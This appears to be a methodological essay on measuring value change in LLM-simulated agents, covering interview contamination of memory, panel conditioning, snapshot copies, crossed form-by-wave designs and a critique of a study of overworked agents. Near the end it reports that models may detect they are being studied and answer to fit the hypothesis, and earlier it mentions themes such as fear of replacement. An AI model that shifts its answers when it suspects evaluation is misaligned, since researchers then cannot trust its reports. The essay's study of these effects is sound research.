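A record of an earlier interview closely matches the next one because it contains the same question. Suppose Ines's memory from day 2 reads "An interviewer asked how important it is to me to be loyal to my friends, and I said that is like me." Its relevance to the loyalty question is 1.0, but it is old and unimportant, so recency and importance add only 0.4. Under Smallville's scoring, the total of 1.4 is too low for the memory to be included in the prompt. A program that ranks memories by similarity alone, as Lyfe Agents does, would put it first. Repeating the exact wording at every wave makes this match as close as possible, though it is otherwise good practice.

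Showing a model its old answer can hide a real change, because models tend to stick to what they have already said. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models which of two latitudes was correct for a city, and then asked again. The second prompt either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". Most versions also gave advice from a fictional second model. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13.1 per cent of cases when the prompt showed the first answer, and in 32.5 per cent when the prompt hid it. It never changed its answer when the prompt showed the first answer and gave no advice.

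These were factual questions put to a model with no assigned character, so the percentages don't apply to values, but the same tendency could easily mislead a study of drift. Suppose Ines averages 4.5 for loyalty on day 2. On day 12, a copy with no record of the first interview averages 3.6, while a copy with her old answer in its prompt averages 4.3. A team that left the interview in her memory would report a fall of 0.2 instead of 0.9.

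A stored interview can also create a change by making its topic more prominent. In Smallville, an agent reflects on its latest 100 records once the sum of recent importance ratings passes 150. If the program stored each answer to a 40-item questionnaire as a separate memory with an importance of 4, the interview alone would add 160 points and trigger a reflection on 100 records, 40 of them questionnaire answers. The model might well generate the conclusion that Ines cares deeply about loyalty, which the program would also store. She could then bring up the subject with her neighbours, and the next wave of interviews would show a town more concerned with loyalty than before.

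In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026) tested how a growing record of answers affects later ones. In 200 sessions, they interviewed ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini about their lives, either as therapy clients or in an ordinary autobiographical interview. They kept all the earlier questions and answers in the conversation in half of the sessions, and asked every question in a fresh context in the rest. They then counted recurring themes in the answers, such as shame, constraint and fear of replacement.

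Averaged over whole sessions, keeping the history made little difference (0.13 standard deviations, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.15 to 0.41). Both kinds of session began with an average of 2.33 themes in the first answer. The number then rose by 0.044 per question in the continuous sessions and fell by 0.037 per question in the reset ones, which asked the same questions in fresh contexts. Someone who had run only continuous sessions would therefore have reported that the themes grew stronger.

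The effect also depended on the model. On the first personal question after some unrelated requests, such as one for a recipe, ChatGPT and Grok produced clearly more themes with the history than without it, while Gemini showed little difference. The models were describing themselves as AI systems in one conversation, whereas Ines plays a character and her interviews are days apart. Her program might retrieve only a fragment of an old interview or none of it.

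### Panel conditioning in people

Survey researchers have the same worry about people who take part in a survey more than once. They call it panel conditioning when having taken part before changes people's attitudes, behaviour or answers. Halpern-Manners (2013), in *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys*, looked for it in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. In 2006, the survey began recruiting people for up to three interviews, two years apart. The study compared the 2008 answers of 1,536 people who had first taken part in 2006 with those of 1,581 newcomers.

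People who return for a second interview may differ from those who drop out, and that alone could produce a gap between the groups. Halpern-Manners therefore included only newcomers who came back for the following round in 2010. This meant that everyone in the comparison took part at least twice, and the groups differed in 2008 mainly in whether they had answered the questions before.

The two groups differed at the 5 per cent significance level on 35 of 297 questions, when chance alone would produce about 15. Among experienced respondents, 35 per cent said that sex before marriage was always or almost always wrong, compared with 31 per cent of newcomers. Experienced respondents were also more likely to say that the current level of public assistance for Black Americans was about right (54 per cent, compared with 44 per cent of newcomers). As a check, Halpern-Manners compared the groups'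 answers to 19 questions that were new to both. Only one differed at that level, about what chance predicts, so the groups probably didn't differ much to begin with.

Pew Research Center's *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* (2021) found less cause for concern. In November 2019, all members of its online panel answered a survey about news. Over the next 11 months, Pew asked a random 1,000 of them nothing more about news and invited the other 10,855 to six more surveys on the subject. At the end, 57 per cent of the smaller group said they followed government and public affairs most of the time, compared with 50 per cent of the larger group. Pew favours the explanation that people answer more honestly once they trust the interviewer, but acknowledges that tiredness or rushing could have the same effect.

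Pew did find one sign of a change in behaviour. People seemed slightly more likely to register to vote after joining the panel. In October 2018, 76 per cent of that year's recruits were registered, compared with 79 to 82 per cent of people who had joined earlier.

Most of these effects are a few percentage points in people, but they could be larger in simulated agents. Someone who answered a question two years ago has probably forgotten the exact words, whereas a program can put the old question and answer into the prompt word for word. Interviews in a simulation may also be only days apart. In a separate experiment, Halpern-Manners re-interviewed people after either a month or a year, and panel conditioning tended to be strongest when the interviews were close together.

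### What deleting the question can't fix

An interview can't affect later waves if the program removes it from memory, but each question can still affect its own answer. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) studied this in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model held 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. After every turn, the researchers asked the model to rate how happy, interested, focused and impulsive it was from 0 to 9, in separate questions. They left these questions and answers out of the conversation, so they didn't appear in later turns.

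The researchers compared the ratings with readings of the model's internal state. For happiness, for example, they had the model answer questions as if it were happy and as if it were sad, and found the direction in which its internal numbers differed. They could then measure how far the model was along that direction at any point in a conversation. Pushing a model along one of these directions generally changed its replies as expected, according to a separate model that judged the replies.

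Over the ten turns, the average rating rose for all four states, by 0.3 to 0.9 points. The internal readings, taken from the model's replies before any rating question, rose for impulsivity but fell for happiness, interest and focus. The ratings alone would have suggested that the models were growing happier, more interested and more focused.

The rating question itself also shifted the readings. Martorell and Bianchi took one reading just before the model gave its rating and another just before it began its next ordinary reply. The two differed by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous reply, which has nothing to do with feelings, shifted the readings by the same amount.

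The ratings were more closely related to the readings taken after the question than to those taken before it, but neither link was strong. Even among the combinations of model and state with a clear positive link, the later readings explained about 14 per cent of the variation in ratings, and the earlier ones about 2 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that some of this difference may arise because the later reading partly picks up the number the model is about to write.

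The researchers asked assistants about their feelings, not characters about their values, and used only one wording for each state, so the experiment gives no estimate of how much a loyalty question would disturb Ines. But it is a good reason not to treat a rating as a measure of her state just before the question. A team that looks inside the model should include an unrelated question as a control, since the shift after the loyalty question may be no larger than the shift after any other question.

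### Interviewing copies

An interview can leave changes in Ines's memory even after the transcript is deleted from it. In Smallville, a memory's recency depends on when the program last retrieved it, so a question about loyalty that retrieves the theft makes that memory count as recent again, even if the program stores nothing from the interview. Lyfe Agents removes old memories that closely resemble new ones, so if Ines retells the theft to an interviewer, her retelling could replace the original record.

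It is safer never to interview the original agent:

1. Pause the simulation and save a full snapshot of every agent, including its description, its memories and their retrieval times, its current summary and plans, and the model settings.
2. Load a fresh copy of the snapshot for each question or short page of questions, and again for every repeat and every alternative form.
3. Save the answers, the full prompts and the lists of retrieved memories somewhere the simulation doesn't read.
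4. Delete the copies and resume the simulation from the original snapshot.
5. Check that the agents' saved state is exactly the same as it was before the interviews.
6. Keep some agents uninterviewed until the last wave.

The uninterviewed agents live through the same events as everyone else, unlike agents in a no-experience arm, who miss the events under study. Comparing them with the interviewed agents therefore shows whether interviewing has changed the latter. Suppose the team interviews 50 residents on days 2, 7 and 12, and the other 50 only on day 12. If the copies were separate, the two groups should differ on day 12 only by chance, which would produce gaps of around 0.2, as in the split-ballot example. If the groups instead average 4.2 and 3.8, the gap of 0.4 suggests that something from the earlier interviews got back into the town.

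Researchers have to choose the group at random and in advance. *The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024*, a survey of Austrian voters, had no independent fresh samples to compare with its panel, so it looked at whether answer quality varied with the number of waves people had completed (up to 23). But people who stay for 23 waves may have been more careful respondents from the start.

If the interviews do stay in memory, comparing interviewed and uninterviewed agents in the same town can underestimate the interviews' effect. Ines might tell an uninterviewed neighbour about the questions, and loyalty would then become a topic for both groups. Using separate towns avoids this, if some have interviews during the simulation and the others have none until the end. But runs of the same town can turn out very differently. In a harder version of the murder mystery in Lyfe Agents, the agent Marta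 named the culprit in 33 per cent of interviews after the simulation, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points. With that much variation, it would take about 22 runs to bring the standard error of the average down to 10 points.

A team that has already run a simulation with the interviews left in memory can still measure part of the resulting bias by interviewing two copies of each agent from the day-12 snapshot, one with the records of earlier interviews and one without. Kumaran and colleagues made a similar comparison when they showed or hid the first answer. This method captures only the direct effect of the records, because both copies keep any reflections and conversations that grew out of the interviews.

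### When the interview is part of the agent's life

Discarding the copies also discards any effect the interview would have had on the agent. A person who tells an interviewer "I would never let a friend down" may think about it afterwards, or feel bound by it the next time a friend asks for help. This can't happen to an agent whose interviews are all discarded, so the results apply only to agents that nobody has questioned. That is usually what a researcher studying how theft affects loyalty wants, but it is a real loss if the simulation is about counselling, job interviews or a journalist who keeps returning to the same town.

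Whether agents remember earlier interviews also matters when a team compares them with people in a panel survey, because those people remembered something of the earlier rounds. Agents interviewed through discarded copies are closer to first-time respondents, so they are best compared with a fresh sample of people, if the survey has one.

The solution is to separate interviews that are events in the simulation from interviews that measure an agent's values. If a reporter in the harbour town asks Ines about loyalty on day 5, the program stores the conversation like any other event, and she can dwell on it or repeat it to her friends. On day 12, the researchers measure her values by interviewing copies of her, which they then discard. To find out what effect the conversation about loyalty had, they can run other simulations of the town in which the reporter asks about the weather instead.

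## Separating the effect of the questions from the effect of experience

Interviewing copies keeps old questions out of Ines's memory, but it doesn't show why her loyalty rating fell. For that, a team needs to know how she would have answered a different form on the same day, and how she would have answered if her friend had never sold the tools. A crossed design, in which every agent answers every form at every wave, can supply the first, and an extra group of agents can supply the second. The steps are:

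1. Fix the version of the model.
2. Write several equivalent forms of the interview.
3. Give every form to fresh copies of every agent at every wave.
4. Repeat each interview to measure the sampling noise.
5. Add a no-experience arm: copies of the agents that answer at the same waves but receive neutral text of equal length instead of the events under study.

Two forms are equivalent if a reasonable researcher would accept either as a question about the same value, even if they get different answers, as they often will. Kreutner and colleagues report that after a paraphrase, Llama-3.3-70B gave fully stable answers to 66 per cent of questions, and Llama-3.1-8B to only 16 per cent. Their software can paraphrase questions and swap in synonyms automatically, but someone should read the results, since replacing "loyal" with "faithful" could turn a question about friends into one about marriage.

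If several items measure the same value, the team should also check that those items group together in every form. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė note that scores from two language versions of a questionnaire aren't directly comparable if the items group differently in each. The same applies to two wordings in one language.

### Keeping the model the same

Hosted models can change without announcement. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) put the same questions to five configurations of commercial chatbots twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026. Among other things, the chatbots scored 40 actions by American presidents from −5 to 5 for their long-term effect on the country.

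Two runs on the same day, with identical prompts, differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.55 points per action. Runs on consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than that. Vasilyev attributes this increase mostly to the order of the items, which changed every day, because one more day of news could hardly alter the judgement of a decision made months or years earlier. For four of the five configurations, the difference then grew slowly, by another 0.06 to 0.14 points for answers 25 days apart.

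The larger shifts were sudden. When Mistral moved the account to a new interface, its chatbot's average confidence in its scores dropped from 4.1 to 2.9 out of 5. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 answered differently and also gave a later knowledge cutoff date. On five days in mid-September, Claude Opus 5 became much more neutral. The share of actions it scored as zero rose from 0.3 to 8 per cent at one setting and from 2.5 to 14 per cent at the other. Neither the interface nor the model's description of itself showed any sign of the change, which ended on the day Anthropic released a newer model.

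These were consumer chat services with no assigned character, and a team that pays for a numbered model version has more control. But a team that used Opus 5 through the chat interface and interviewed its agents on 14 September and again on 15 September might have reported that the agents had lost their convictions.

Snapshots solve most of this problem because simulated days don't have to match real ones. The team can save every agent on days 2 and 12, then interview all the snapshots together in random order after the simulation ends. Any change in the service then affects both waves alike. A new model version could still alter what the agents do during the simulation, so the no-experience arm should run at the same time as the main one.

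If the team can't postpone the interviews, it can interview the day-2 snapshot again on the real date of each later wave. That copy has had no new experiences since day 2, so any shift in its answers beyond sampling noise comes from changes in the service.

### Form effect, wave effect and interaction

Let Y(A,1) be an agent's average answer to form A at wave 1, and so on for the other combinations. Then

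form effect at wave 1 = Y(B,1) − Y(A,1)

wave effect under form A = Y(A,2) − Y(A,1)

interaction = wave effect under form B − wave effect under form A

The form effect at wave 2 and the wave effect under form B follow the same pattern. If the interaction is zero, both forms show the same change between waves. Suppose Ines's averages on Schwartz's six-point scale are:

| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave effect |
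|---|---|---|---|
| Form A | 4.2 | 4.0 | −0.2 |
| Form B | 3.8 | 3.6 | −0.2 |
| Form effect | −0.4 | −0.4 | |

A team that used form A at wave 1 and form B at wave 2 would report a change of 3.6 − 4.2 = −0.6. Of this, −0.4 comes from the form and −0.2 from the wave. A team that used form B first and then form A would report 4.0 − 3.8 = +0.2, so Ines would seem to have become more loyal. Using either form at both waves gives a change of −0.2.

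The wave effect covers everything that differs between the two days. Besides losing her tools, Ines has accumulated ten days of other memories, her prompt may be longer, and the date in it is later. The no-experience arm shows how far her answers move without the events under study:

effect of experience = wave effect with the events − wave effect without them

If copies of Ines in the no-experience arm move by −0.05, experience accounts for −0.2 − (−0.05) = −0.15. The reported fall of 0.6 then consists of 0.40 from the change of form, 0.05 from the passing of time and 0.15, a quarter of the total, from what happened to her.

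### What to put in the no-experience arm

An agent's answers may change even when nothing important happens to it. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026), five models played patients in conversation with a scripted listener who asked simple questions and offered no opinions. Each model filled in a clinical questionnaire after three, six and nine exchanges. In four of the five models, the average score rose between the first questionnaire and the last, by 0.08 to 0.22 points on a scale from 0 to 6. The conversations were about eating, however, so the topic itself may have affected the scores.

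A few months earlier, much the same team had found almost no drift in self-reports. In *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), seven models played characters with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms through 18 turns of neutral conversation. Their average self-reports moved by no more than 0.2 points on a 36-point scale. But when other models rated the conversations, the symptom ratings fell by 2.4 points for characters with moderate levels and 3.5 points for those with high levels, so the self-reports did not reflect a change in how the characters came across. Because these results differ so much, a team has to measure the drift of its own agents.

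The choice of comparison group can change the conclusion. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, created groups of eight copies of one model, identical except for a private briefing. In the main condition, the agents spent 30 rounds discussing how to divide a budget. Before and after, each agent answered a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to budgets. The researchers measured drift as the sum of the absolute changes in five traits, each scored on a five-point scale.

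| Between the two questionnaires, the agents | Drift, community grant | Drift, workforce budget |
|---|---|---|
| did nothing | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| wrote about the budget alone | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| discussed the budget with each other | 1.68 | 1.63 |

Agents that held discussions drifted about 0.9 points more than idle agents in both scenarios. Agents that wrote alone, using the same number of calls to the model, showed about three quarters of that increase. The difference between discussing and writing alone was 0.23 points in one scenario and 0.20 in the other, which Zheng and colleagues couldn't distinguish from chance. If they had compared discussion only with the idle group, they could easily have attributed the whole 0.9 points to social contact.

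The first row of the table also shows a drawback of absolute changes. They never cancel out, so random variation counts as drift even in agents that did nothing. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the questionnaire at a temperature of zero, the idle agents' drift disappeared, while the idle and discussing groups differed by 1.23 and 1.09 points. To support a claim that loyalty fell, it is better to average the changes with their plus and minus signs.

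The neutral text needs to be as long as the text it replaces, because length alone can affect a model. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that models did worse on tasks even when the added text was mostly blank space. However, blank space is a poor substitute for ordinary text. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), a small Qwen model answered 59.1 per cent of questions in a knowledge test correctly with no added text, 57.5 per cent with about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) of readable neutral text, 53.9 per cent with the same text hidden from it, and 36 per cent with only blank space. These scores measure knowledge, not values, but they are a good reason to fill the no-experience arm with readable prose.

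The neutral events should be unrelated to the theft from the start, because deleting the sentences about the theft from Ines's real memories isn't enough. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models about issues such as gun control before and after giving them political texts to read. When they blanked out up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each issue, the answers of the two models they tested this way still shifted, and the shifts were not consistently smaller. Evidently, the rest of a text can carry enough of its slant to affect the answers.

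Even a neutral topic can change how an agent later answers questions about its values. In *Stick to your Role!* (2024), simulated characters filled in Schwartz's questionnaire after conversations on different topics, and their values were less stable than people's in every model tested. Those models are old, but it is still wise to write neutral events on several topics, such as the weather, a football match and repairs to the quay.

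To find out how a model's earlier replies affected its later ones, *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaced each earlier reply with a neutral phrase, repeated until it had exactly as many words as the original. A team studying an agent with a memory can replace each remembered event in the same way, varying the phrases. But the lengths have to match in the final prompt, because a neutral memory adds nothing to the prompt if the program never retrieves it.

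Differences in how often agents reflect can also distort the comparison. In a program like Smallville's, the agents that lived through the thefts would reflect more often because their memories would be rated more important, and part of the measured effect of experience would come from the extra reflections. To exclude this effect, the team can schedule reflections at the same times in both arms.

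### When the forms disagree about the change

Now suppose that the wave-2 averages are 4.2 for form A and 3.2 for form B:

| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form A | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Form B | 3.8 | 3.2 | −0.6 |
| Form effect | −0.4 | −1.0 | |

A team that used form A and then form B would report a change of −1.0. To divide this between the form and the wave, one can go from the first answer to the last in two steps, and the result depends on which step comes first:

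- Changing the form first moves the average from 4.2 to 3.8, and changing the wave then moves it to 3.2. The form accounts for −0.4, or 40 per cent of the total.
- Changing the wave first leaves the average at 4.2, and changing the form then moves it to 3.2. The form accounts for −1.0, or 100 per cent.

Both calculations are correct. In symbols,

reported change = form effect at wave 1 + wave effect under form A + interaction

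or −1.0 = −0.4 + 0 − 0.6. The interaction appears only when the form and the wave both change, so it belongs to neither of them alone. The first calculation assigns it to the wave and the second assigns it to the form. Averaging the two gives 70 per cent, which splits the interaction equally. That is a reasonable convention if a single number is unavoidable, but nothing in the data favours an equal split, and a team that reports 70 per cent should also report the 40 and the 100.

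The interaction may be the most interesting part of the result. If form A asks about being loyal to friends and form B about standing by them whatever they do, then Ines still considers herself loyal, but no longer unconditionally. That would be a sensible reaction to having her tools sold. The team should subtract the no-experience arm again, this time for each form separately, in case scores on form B fall in that arm too.

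An interaction can also result from the scale used to measure change. Suppose that after wave 1 the share saying Yes falls from 90 to 80 per cent under one yes/no form and from 60 to 40 per cent under another. The second fall is twice as large in percentage points, but events have reduced the odds of a Yes by the same factor under both forms. The team should therefore check whether an interaction remains on a different scale before trying to explain it.

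Researchers sometimes report how much of the variance in all the answers comes from wording, but this share can be small even when wording changes some characters' scores by several points. In the ADHD experiment by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, differences between three equivalent versions of the character description explained only 0.5 per cent of the variance in self-reports. Yet for a character with moderate symptoms, the three versions gave averages of 15.1, 19.3 and 21.1 out of 36. The share was small partly because average scores ranged so widely between characters, from about 1 for low symptoms to 29 for high. The version that gave the lowest scores for moderate symptoms also gave the highest for severe ones, so its effects partly cancelled out. A six-point gap could easily hide a change between waves, whatever its share of the total variance.

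### How many repeats, forms and runs

If σ is the standard deviation of one agent's answers to the same question in the same state, and the team asks the question R times at each wave, then

standard error of one agent's change = σ × √(2/R)

The 2 is there because both waves are noisy. With a standard deviation of 0.6, slightly less than in the earlier example of Ines's day-2 answers, the standard errors are:

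| Answers per wave | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.27 |

With one answer per wave, a fall of 0.6 in Ines's rating would be unremarkable. Even ten answers per wave are too few to establish an effect of 0.15. That requires a standard error of about 0.075, which takes 128 answers per wave, or twice as many once the team subtracts an equally noisy no-experience arm. Measuring the average change across a large town takes far fewer answers per resident. With 100 residents giving three answers each per wave, the standard error from sampling noise is about 0.05.

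The noise varies a lot between questions and characters, so a short pilot is the best guide to how many repeats a study needs. In Haase and colleagues' eating-disorder experiment, 30 per cent of the combinations of item and condition produced the same answer in all 50 runs. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) gave each persona a personality questionnaire five times in shuffled order. All five results were identical for 61 per cent of the scores, but the widest spread was 2.67 points on a five-point scale.

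Repeats do nothing about differences between forms. If form A averages 4.2 and form B 3.8, a thousand repeats will only measure the gap of 0.4 more precisely. The same goes for interactions. Suppose that the wave effect varies from form to form with a standard deviation of 0.3, by the same amounts for every agent, and the team can afford ten answers per agent at each wave. Counting both sources of uncertainty, the standard errors are:

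| Use of the ten answers | One agent | Average of 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| One form, ten times | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Ten forms, once each | 0.28 | 0.10 |

Adding more residents hardly helps the team with one form, because all of them share that form's peculiarity.

Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, showed that this can make ordinary statistical tests find false differences far too often. They had ten models play shoppers, each with an age, gender, occupation, income and marital status. The shoppers read a customer's remark about buying sneakers and said whether the product interested them. The researchers wrote 50 paraphrases of the remark, split them into two sets, and tested whether the shoppers preferred one set to the other. Since both sets paraphrased the same remark, a test with a 5 per cent threshold should find a difference in about 5 per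 cent of cases. Two common tests for paired answers, the sign test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, found one in more than 80 per cent of cases in some settings.

Those tests treat each shopper as a separate piece of evidence. But if "trainers" is a little more appealing than "athletic casual shoes", the wording will shift many shoppers' choices in the same direction. In the nine models where Helm and Priebe could estimate it, 9 to 48 per cent of the variation due to wording was common to all the shoppers. A team that changes its wording between waves and then tests whether its 100 residents changed makes the same mistake.

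Their own test treats the wordings as the pieces of evidence instead. Adapted to interview waves, with every form used at both waves, it goes as follows:

1. For each form, average the change between waves over all agents.
2. Average these figures over the forms.
3. Give each form's figure a random plus or minus sign and take the average again. Do this many times, or go through every combination of signs if there are few forms.
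4. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the real one.

If there is no general change, each form is as likely to show a rise as a fall of the same size. Suppose six forms show changes of −0.4, −0.3, −0.3, −0.2, −0.1 and +0.1, an average of −0.2. There are 64 ways to assign the signs, and 6 of them give an average at least that far from zero, so the p-value is 6/64, or 0.09. If the last form had shown −0.1 instead, only 2 of the 64 would be as extreme, for a p-value of 0.03. With five forms, the p-value can't go below 2/32, or 0.06, even if all five change in the same direction, so a team using the usual 5 per cent threshold needs at least six.

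Helm and Priebe advise spending a limited budget on more wordings before more repeats or personas. Their simulated shoppers had no memories and gave only yes/no answers, so the best balance may differ for a simulated town, but the same reasoning applies. They also asked about boots, and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model preferred sneakers while a Qwen model of the same size preferred boots. A finding about Ines's town therefore applies only to the model that ran it until someone repeats the study with another model.

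The number of separate runs also matters. Residents of one town share a history, so a chance event on day 4 can move many of them together. Zheng and colleagues calculate that treating the eight agents in each of their groups as independent could overstate the evidence by a factor of up to 1.91. They average the agents within each run and compare the runs. With three runs in each arm, the smallest possible p-value in their test is 0.10. With four, by the same reasoning, it is 0.03. The wording test doesn't cover this source of error, so a general claim about theft and loyalty needs several forms and several towns.

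### A comparison with people

A team that has measured how much its agents change without the events under study may want to know whether people are as stable. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, analysed data from about 2,000 people who had answered the same questions twice, usually about four weeks apart. They subtracted the average answer to each question from every person's answer, leaving only how that person differed from the average. The variance in these differences was 61.2 per cent stable between the two occasions and 38.8 per cent noise.

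Ahn and colleagues then split the stable part, 61.2 percentage points, into two components. A general tendency to answer higher or lower than other people accounted for only 6.4 points. The other 54.8 were specific to the combination of person and question, as when somebody likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes coriander. This is mildly reassuring for users of Schwartz's questionnaire, because his correction for each respondent's average would remove little of what makes people's answers stable.

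A team can compare its agents with this figure by subtracting the no-experience arm's average answer to each question from each agent's answer, then correlating the remainders across the two waves. The human figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.61, close to the 0.62 for benevolence among Schwartz's German students. Individual answers can still change considerably at this correlation. If people's answers to a question have a standard deviation of 1 point, the change in one person's answer has a standard deviation of about 0.9.

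The benchmark counts real changes of mind over the four weeks as noise, and its questions covered subjects such as economic preferences and support for policies, not Schwartz's values. An agent can also score higher than people for uninteresting reasons, such as a temperature of zero, at which an unchanged prompt usually gives a correlation of 1. The figure of 61.2 per cent can therefore show whether a town's answers are unusually rigid or erratic by human standards, but not how much of a particular change came from the questions.

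### Does the agent have a value apart from its answers?

The calculations so far treat the questions as a source of error in measuring Ines's loyalty. One could object that a simulated character has no loyalty apart from its answers, so the questions have nothing to distort. With a person, one can at least suppose that an attitude lasts from one interview to the next, but Ines is stored as a file between interviews.

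Some evidence supports this objection. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) compared the profiles of 56 models on items worded in one direction with their profiles on reversed items. The profiles often differed substantially, even for leading models, and the bias behind this was about twice as large in open-weight models as in proprietary ones. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) argues that a model's traits form a distribution that varies with the input, rather than staying fixed. Geng and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring a model's beliefs by what it answers and does, and leave its internal state to later work.

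The usual reply is that a disposition can be real without being a separate object inside the agent. A glass on a shelf is fragile because it would easily break if someone dropped it, knocked it or poured boiling water into it. On day 2 there is likewise a fact about how Ines would answer a hundred reasonable questions about loyalty, even if nobody asks them. Helm and Priebe make a related point when they say that a model one can only query is completely characterised by its distributions of responses. If the theft lowers Ines's answers across many forms of the questions, it has changed her dispositions, and we can say so without assuming a hidden value.

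Averages can also be much steadier than single answers. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) examined 50 models that were given some questionnaire items twice. For three items with identical prompts, the two answers matched in only 70.5 per cent of cases. But when the researchers averaged each model's answers over 35 items that appeared in two questionnaires, the two averages correlated at 0.915 across models. This shows that a model's average over many answers can be reproducible. It doesn't show that different wordings produce similar answers, because the repeated items had the same text.

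The two views lead to different calculations. If an agent has no values apart from its answers, the two forms measure different quantities. In the second example, Ines's answer about being loyal stayed at 4.2 and her answer about standing by friends whatever they do fell by 0.6, and on this view there is nothing more to find out. The −1.0 is the form B answer at wave 2 minus the form A answer at wave 1. This mixes the two quantities, so it makes no sense to ask what share of the change came from the questions. The team should report the change under each form, minus the change in the no-experience arm, and claim nothing about loyalty in general.

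If loyalty is a disposition to answer a range of questions in a certain way, the team can average the changes over a sample of forms. In the second example the average is −0.3, but with only two forms whose changes differ this much, its standard error is also 0.3. The result depends on which forms count as questions about loyalty, so the team should choose them before it sees the answers. It should also report the interaction, which shows how well the average is likely to apply to a new wording.

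The disagreement matters little when the forms give similar results. In the first example, if the no-experience arm moves by −0.05 under each form, both calculations give an effect of experience of −0.15. However, only one view gives the team reason to expect a similar figure from a form it hasn't tried.

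## Checking published claims of value change in agents

Published studies of value change in agents rarely use the full crossed design, so a reader usually has to work out how much of a reported change the questions could have caused. That depends mainly on which agents or moments the researchers compared and whether the questions could have affected one side more than the other.

### One survey after two kinds of work

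In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (2026), Imas, Hall and Nguyen tested whether working conditions change the political attitudes that AI agents express. They ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. In each session, the model played "Worker C", one of four workers on a text-processing team, and summarised a technical document according to a strict rubric. The researchers varied four conditions and ran every combination of them:

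- The manager either accepted the work quickly with specific feedback, or sent it back for five or six rounds without explaining what was wrong.
- The workers received equal pay, or pay that favoured the better performers, the winners of a coin flip or a human-operated system.
- The manager was respectful or curt.
- Half of the agents learned that low performers might be shut down and replaced.

Afterwards, every agent took the same survey, rating from 1 to 7 how much it agreed with statements about the legitimacy of the system, redistribution, inequality, unions, meritocracy and what companies owe to AI models.

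Only the kind of work made much difference. The models expressed less faith in the system after the grinding version. Their answers shifted by about 2 to 5 per cent of the scale, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points. The largest standardised effect was a Cohen's d of −0.6, for Sonnet 4.5. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups, so if a shift of 0.3 points produced it, individual answers had a standard deviation of only about 0.5. Answers from repeated runs of one model often vary less than answers from different people, which makes Cohen's d large even when the shift is small. Still, with about 1,840 sessions for each kind of work, chance is not a plausible explanation for an effect of that size.

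Giving every agent the same survey cancels any constant question effect when groups are compared. Suppose a statement such as "Society needs radical restructuring" draws ratings that are 0.5 too high because models tend to agree with statements. If the light-work group would otherwise average 3.0 and the grinding group 3.2, the recorded averages are 3.5 and 3.7, and the difference is still 0.2. Asking only once, after the work, also means no agent has a record of an earlier survey.

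A wording bias that depends on the work doesn't cancel when the groups are compared. An agent whose manager has just rejected its summary six times may be more inclined to agree with whatever it reads next. If the statement's wording adds 0.7 to the average in the grinding group and 0.5 in the light-work group, the recorded averages are 3.9 and 3.5. The difference between the groups is then 0.4 instead of 0.2, so half of it comes from the wording. This is the same kind of interaction as the one between form and wave, with working conditions in place of waves.

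The results for Sonnet 4.5 give some indication of whether this happened. After grinding work, it also expressed more support for redistribution and unions, more criticism of inequality, and a stronger belief that AI companies owe their models fair treatment. A general rise in agreement could produce all of these, but it should also have raised belief in meritocracy, and Imas and colleagues report no such rise.

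They interpret the agents as role-playing. Hall's hypothesis, as ThePrint reported it, is that the grinding condition pushes a model into the persona of someone in a very unpleasant workplace. For research on simulated agents, that would still be an effect of experience, since the work changed the answers. But role-playing makes the effect more likely to depend on the wording of the questions. A question about unions could strengthen the impression that the character is an exploited worker, while a dry question about whether rules are generally fair might not.

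Imas and colleagues also warn that models increasingly detect when they are being studied, and saw clear signs of this in some of the agents' writing. If both groups detected the study equally often and reacted in the same way, the effect would cancel out. But a string of unexplained rejections followed by questions about unions probably looks more like an experiment than a job that goes smoothly, and a model that infers the hypothesis may answer to fit it. According to ThePrint, Hall has begun follow-up studies under more controlled conditions.

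The most useful addition would be a second form of the survey, given to separate copies of each agent at the end of the same session. It would reverse each statement, for example to "Society works well enough as it is", and avoid the vocabulary of labour politics. A similar gap between the groups on both forms would largely rule out wording as the explanation. Other simulations already use reversed items. *ValueFlow* (2026) measures each value with ten yes/no questions, some framed positively and some negatively. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026), ratings of statements for and against a policy correlated at −0.83 to −0.95, so the agents clearly treated them as opposites. Even with such a correlation, the agents' tendency to agree could still shift slightly.

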